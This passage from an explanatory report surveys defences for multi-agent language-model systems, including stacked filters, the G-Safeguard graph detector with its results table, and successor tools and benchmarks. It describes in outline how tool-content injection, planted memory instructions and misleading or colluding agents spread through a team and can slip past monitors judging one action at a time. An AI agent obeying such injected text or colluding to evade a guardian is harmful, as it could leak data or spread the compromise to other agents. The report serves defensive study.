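0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

However, false alarms increase. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and any one filter can block a message, together they block about 3% of harmless messages, or 30 a day in the example above.

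Three copies of one model may share the same blind spot. In the worst case, they all miss the same attacks, so 10% still get through and the company pays for three filters that protect it no better than one.

Different models can share weaknesses too. In the competition's reruns, attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One group of nearly identical attack texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. These results show agents obeying attacks rather than filters missing them, but models with similar training could plausibly share both weaknesses.

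If one filter misses 10% of attacks and two further filters each miss half of what reaches them, 2.5% of attacks get through. That is 25 times the 0.1% that would get through if the three filters each missed 10% independently. A format or permission check may therefore add more protection than another language model, because it fails for different reasons.

### G-Safeguard: from messages to a cut connection

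A filter that reads one message at a time can miss a pattern across several, such as three agents changing their answers after hearing from the same colleague. Graph-based detectors also use information about who sent what to whom. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built an early detector of this kind, which later studies use for comparison. It runs after each round of conversation:

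1. The program builds a graph of the conversation, with a point for each agent and an arrow for each connection. A text-embedding model converts what each agent has written, and the messages along each arrow, into lists of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists.
2. A graph neural network, a model that learns from connected data, updates each agent's list using the lists of the agents that send it messages.
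3. A classifier turns each updated list into a probability that the agent is under attack, and the program marks the riskiest agents as suspects.
4. The program removes each suspect's outgoing connections for the next round. The suspect can still receive messages, but no other agent reads its replies.

In simplified form, the second and third steps are

hᵢ′ = COMB(hᵢ, AGGR{ψ(hⱼ, eⱼᵢ) : agent j sends to agent i})

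pᵢ = σ(f(hᵢ′))

Here hᵢ is agent i's list and eⱼᵢ represents the messages from j to i. The function ψ combines a sender's list with its messages, AGGR merges the results from all senders, and COMB adds the merged result to agent i's own list. Repeating the update brings in information from agents further away. The function f scores the final list, and σ converts the score into a probability.

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on simulated conversations where they knew which agents were attackers. In one type of attack, they assigned some agents to mislead the rest, which gives the attacker more power than planting a record would. The other attacks used hostile tool content and false text in an agent's memory.

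The table shows the share of agents behaving wrongly after three rounds in a star arrangement, where a central agent connects to all the others. Each cell gives the figure without G-Safeguard, then the figure with it.

| Model | Agents told to mislead others | Tool attack | False text in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 48.8%, 29.1% | 40.2%, 3.6% | 13.8%, 11.4% |
| GPT-4o | 41.0%, 29.1% | 6.7%, 0.8% | 22.8%, 8.8% |
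| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6%, 34.0% | 70.7%, 49.1% | 50.6%, 20.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 56.9%, 30.3% | 16.7%, 25.0% | 47.2%, 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.4%, 29.1% | 67.9%, 25.0% | 43.0%, 12.3% |

In the tests with misleading agents, 25 to 32% of agents were wrong before they exchanged any messages. G-Safeguard kept the share close to that level, so it mainly stopped errors from spreading. In all four arrangements tested with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tool attack did more damage with G-Safeguard than without it. This may be because it cut off honest agents that were restraining the others.

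For this test, the researchers trained the detector on teams of eight agents, but it also worked on larger teams. In a team of 80, it reduced the share of agents behaving wrongly from 22.8% to 2.2%. All the models in these tests date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the detector finds an attacker. That delay may be acceptable in a debate that lasts several rounds, but the theft in OMNI-LEAK is complete once the messaging agent sends one email.

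Cutting connections also disrupts a supervisor system more than a debate. In a debate, every agent answers the same question, so the team can do without one of them. In the example system, if the database agent is cut off, no agent can look up Mark's department, and if the supervisor is cut off, all work stops.

### Successors and outside tests

*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats attackers and the agents they have persuaded as separate problems. When the researchers defended only against the attackers, the persuaded agents kept spreading the false content. INFA-Guard therefore replaces each attacker with a copy of the agent it rates safest, and uses a language model to clean up the persuaded agents' replies.

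The copy includes the safe agent's role, memory and tools. This works when agents are interchangeable, but in the example system it could turn a suspect database agent into a second messaging agent.

In a test of tool attacks with GPT-4o mini, 67.5% of agents behaved wrongly without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. With Qwen3-235B, 3.7% of agents behaved wrongly under the tool attack with INFA-Guard and 0.3% with another defence, AgentSafe. This result, from the INFA-Guard paper's own table, contradicts the paper's claim that INFA-Guard has the lowest attack rate in every scenario. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes AgentSafe as a set of fixed rules for message content.

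The same test shows how much a defence can depend on the model. Huang and colleagues' inspector, the agent that corrected messages in a faulty programming team, reduced wrong behaviour on common-sense questions from 59.3% to 26.9% with GPT-4o mini, but only from 79.3% to 76.3% with Qwen3-235B.

Other 2026 systems address different gaps. *PropGuard* traces harmful content back to its source and repairs the damage while letting harmless messages through. *SAIGuard* simulates communication between agents to act earlier. *GroupGuard* looks for agents that attack as a group, a threat most earlier work overlooked. *OpenEvoShield* aims to keep learning as attacks change, unlike G-Safeguard, which is trained once on a fixed set of examples.

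*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, compared 25 detectors on 17,180 steps taken by teams of agents solving puzzles. The teams ran on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The detectors had to find ordinary errors, not attacks. Each detector's score is the probability that it rates a random faulty step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing scores 0.5.

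G-Safeguard scored 0.83 after training on labelled examples. XGBoost, a standard method that uses a table of features and ignores the graph, scored 0.88. Detectors that had no labelled errors to learn from scored 0.70 at best, and a company that has seen few attacks would similarly have few examples for training. The first error in a chain was generally harder to detect than the same kind of error on its own, although catching it early would prevent the most damage.

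In this test, 19.7% of steps contained errors. On such data, 96% of alerts would be real for a filter that catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, compared with 9% in the example with one malicious message in 1,000. Good results on a test where errors or attacks are common therefore don't mean that a detector will be useful in a company where attacks are rare.

Changing the agents' model can also weaken a detector. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) switched its agents from GPT-5 nano to Qwen3-8B, and every detector it tested became less accurate. The study found that changes in what agents write caused more trouble than changes in how they are connected. Developers should therefore retest a detector after changing the agents' model.

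Agents that work together on an attack are harder to catch. *ORBIT* (2026) compared a warning in the system prompt, a monitoring model, a guardian agent and a two-model design, and none did measurably better than the others against colluding agents. The guardian judged one action at a time, and each action could look harmless by itself. *ORBIT* also found that using Qwen3-235B in a star arrangement instead of alone raised attack success from 17% to 36%, though defences could offset the increase.

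### Limiting who reads what

Communication limits reduce a message's reach without anyone having to decide whether it is hostile. They matter most in group chats. They can also make the team less useful. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, which found that defences against instructions that spread between agents can impair collaboration.

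Designers can divide a group chat into threads by trust level. Agents that read web pages or customer records post in one thread, and agents that can send email or change files read another. A program carries selected results between them. This keeps a hostile page out of the context of an agent that can send email, but that agent can no longer see the discussion behind a result or easily ask about it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes two related measures, provenance tags and approved channels that somebody monitors. Separate threads for group chats remain a proposal. The closest tested design is multi-CaMeL, which keeps instructions and data apart in a supervisor-led system.

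The program can also forward only the fields that the next agent needs. If the company has twelve departments, it could accept only one of those twelve names from the database agent. An attacker could still change Sales to Finance, but could not insert an instruction to send email. The restriction also removes useful caveats, such as a note that the database contains two people called Mark. Paul and Nandy tested a similar format check as part of their filter, but did not measure its effect separately.

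An agent with a fresh context receives a short brief for each job instead of the whole transcript. This keeps a hostile post from influencing every later turn, unless the post gets into the brief. However, agents lose the earlier discussion, so they may repeat work or miss a correction. In the closest test, Nagaraja and colleagues gave each robot its own model call. The separation contained the original attack but left the robots' shared memory as another route.

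Deleting old entries from an agent's memory limits attacks that rely on a planted instruction staying there. In the earlier example, an agent that kept such an instruction for six days infected 1.2 others on average. If the program deleted the instruction after four days, the average would be 0.8, so the outbreak should die out. The time limit has to run from when the text first arrived, because otherwise an agent would reset it by rereading a note and saving it again. Users would have to repeat preferences and background information that the agent had forgotten. The case for expiry rests on calculations like this one rather than on a direct test.

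Isolating a suspect agent stops its messages from reaching other agents, but the system also loses that agent's work. Researchers have tested this most directly in G-Safeguard. Cutting an agent's connections still leaves hostile text in its files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a fuller clean-up, which includes rebuilding the agent's saved data, revoking its credentials and turning off automatic forwarding. It argues that such steps can work even before anyone understands the attack. Most of this is a proposal, though the paper reports that a sandbox stopped one tested worm from spreading.

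*Compositional Threat Analysis* also warns that an attack may spread faster than people can respond, which is a reason to isolate agents automatically. But at the alert rates above, isolating the sender after every alert would cut off about ten harmless agents for each compromised one. A developer could limit the damage by first blocking only the suspected agent's messages to recipients outside the company, then isolating it fully if a different kind of check confirms the alert.
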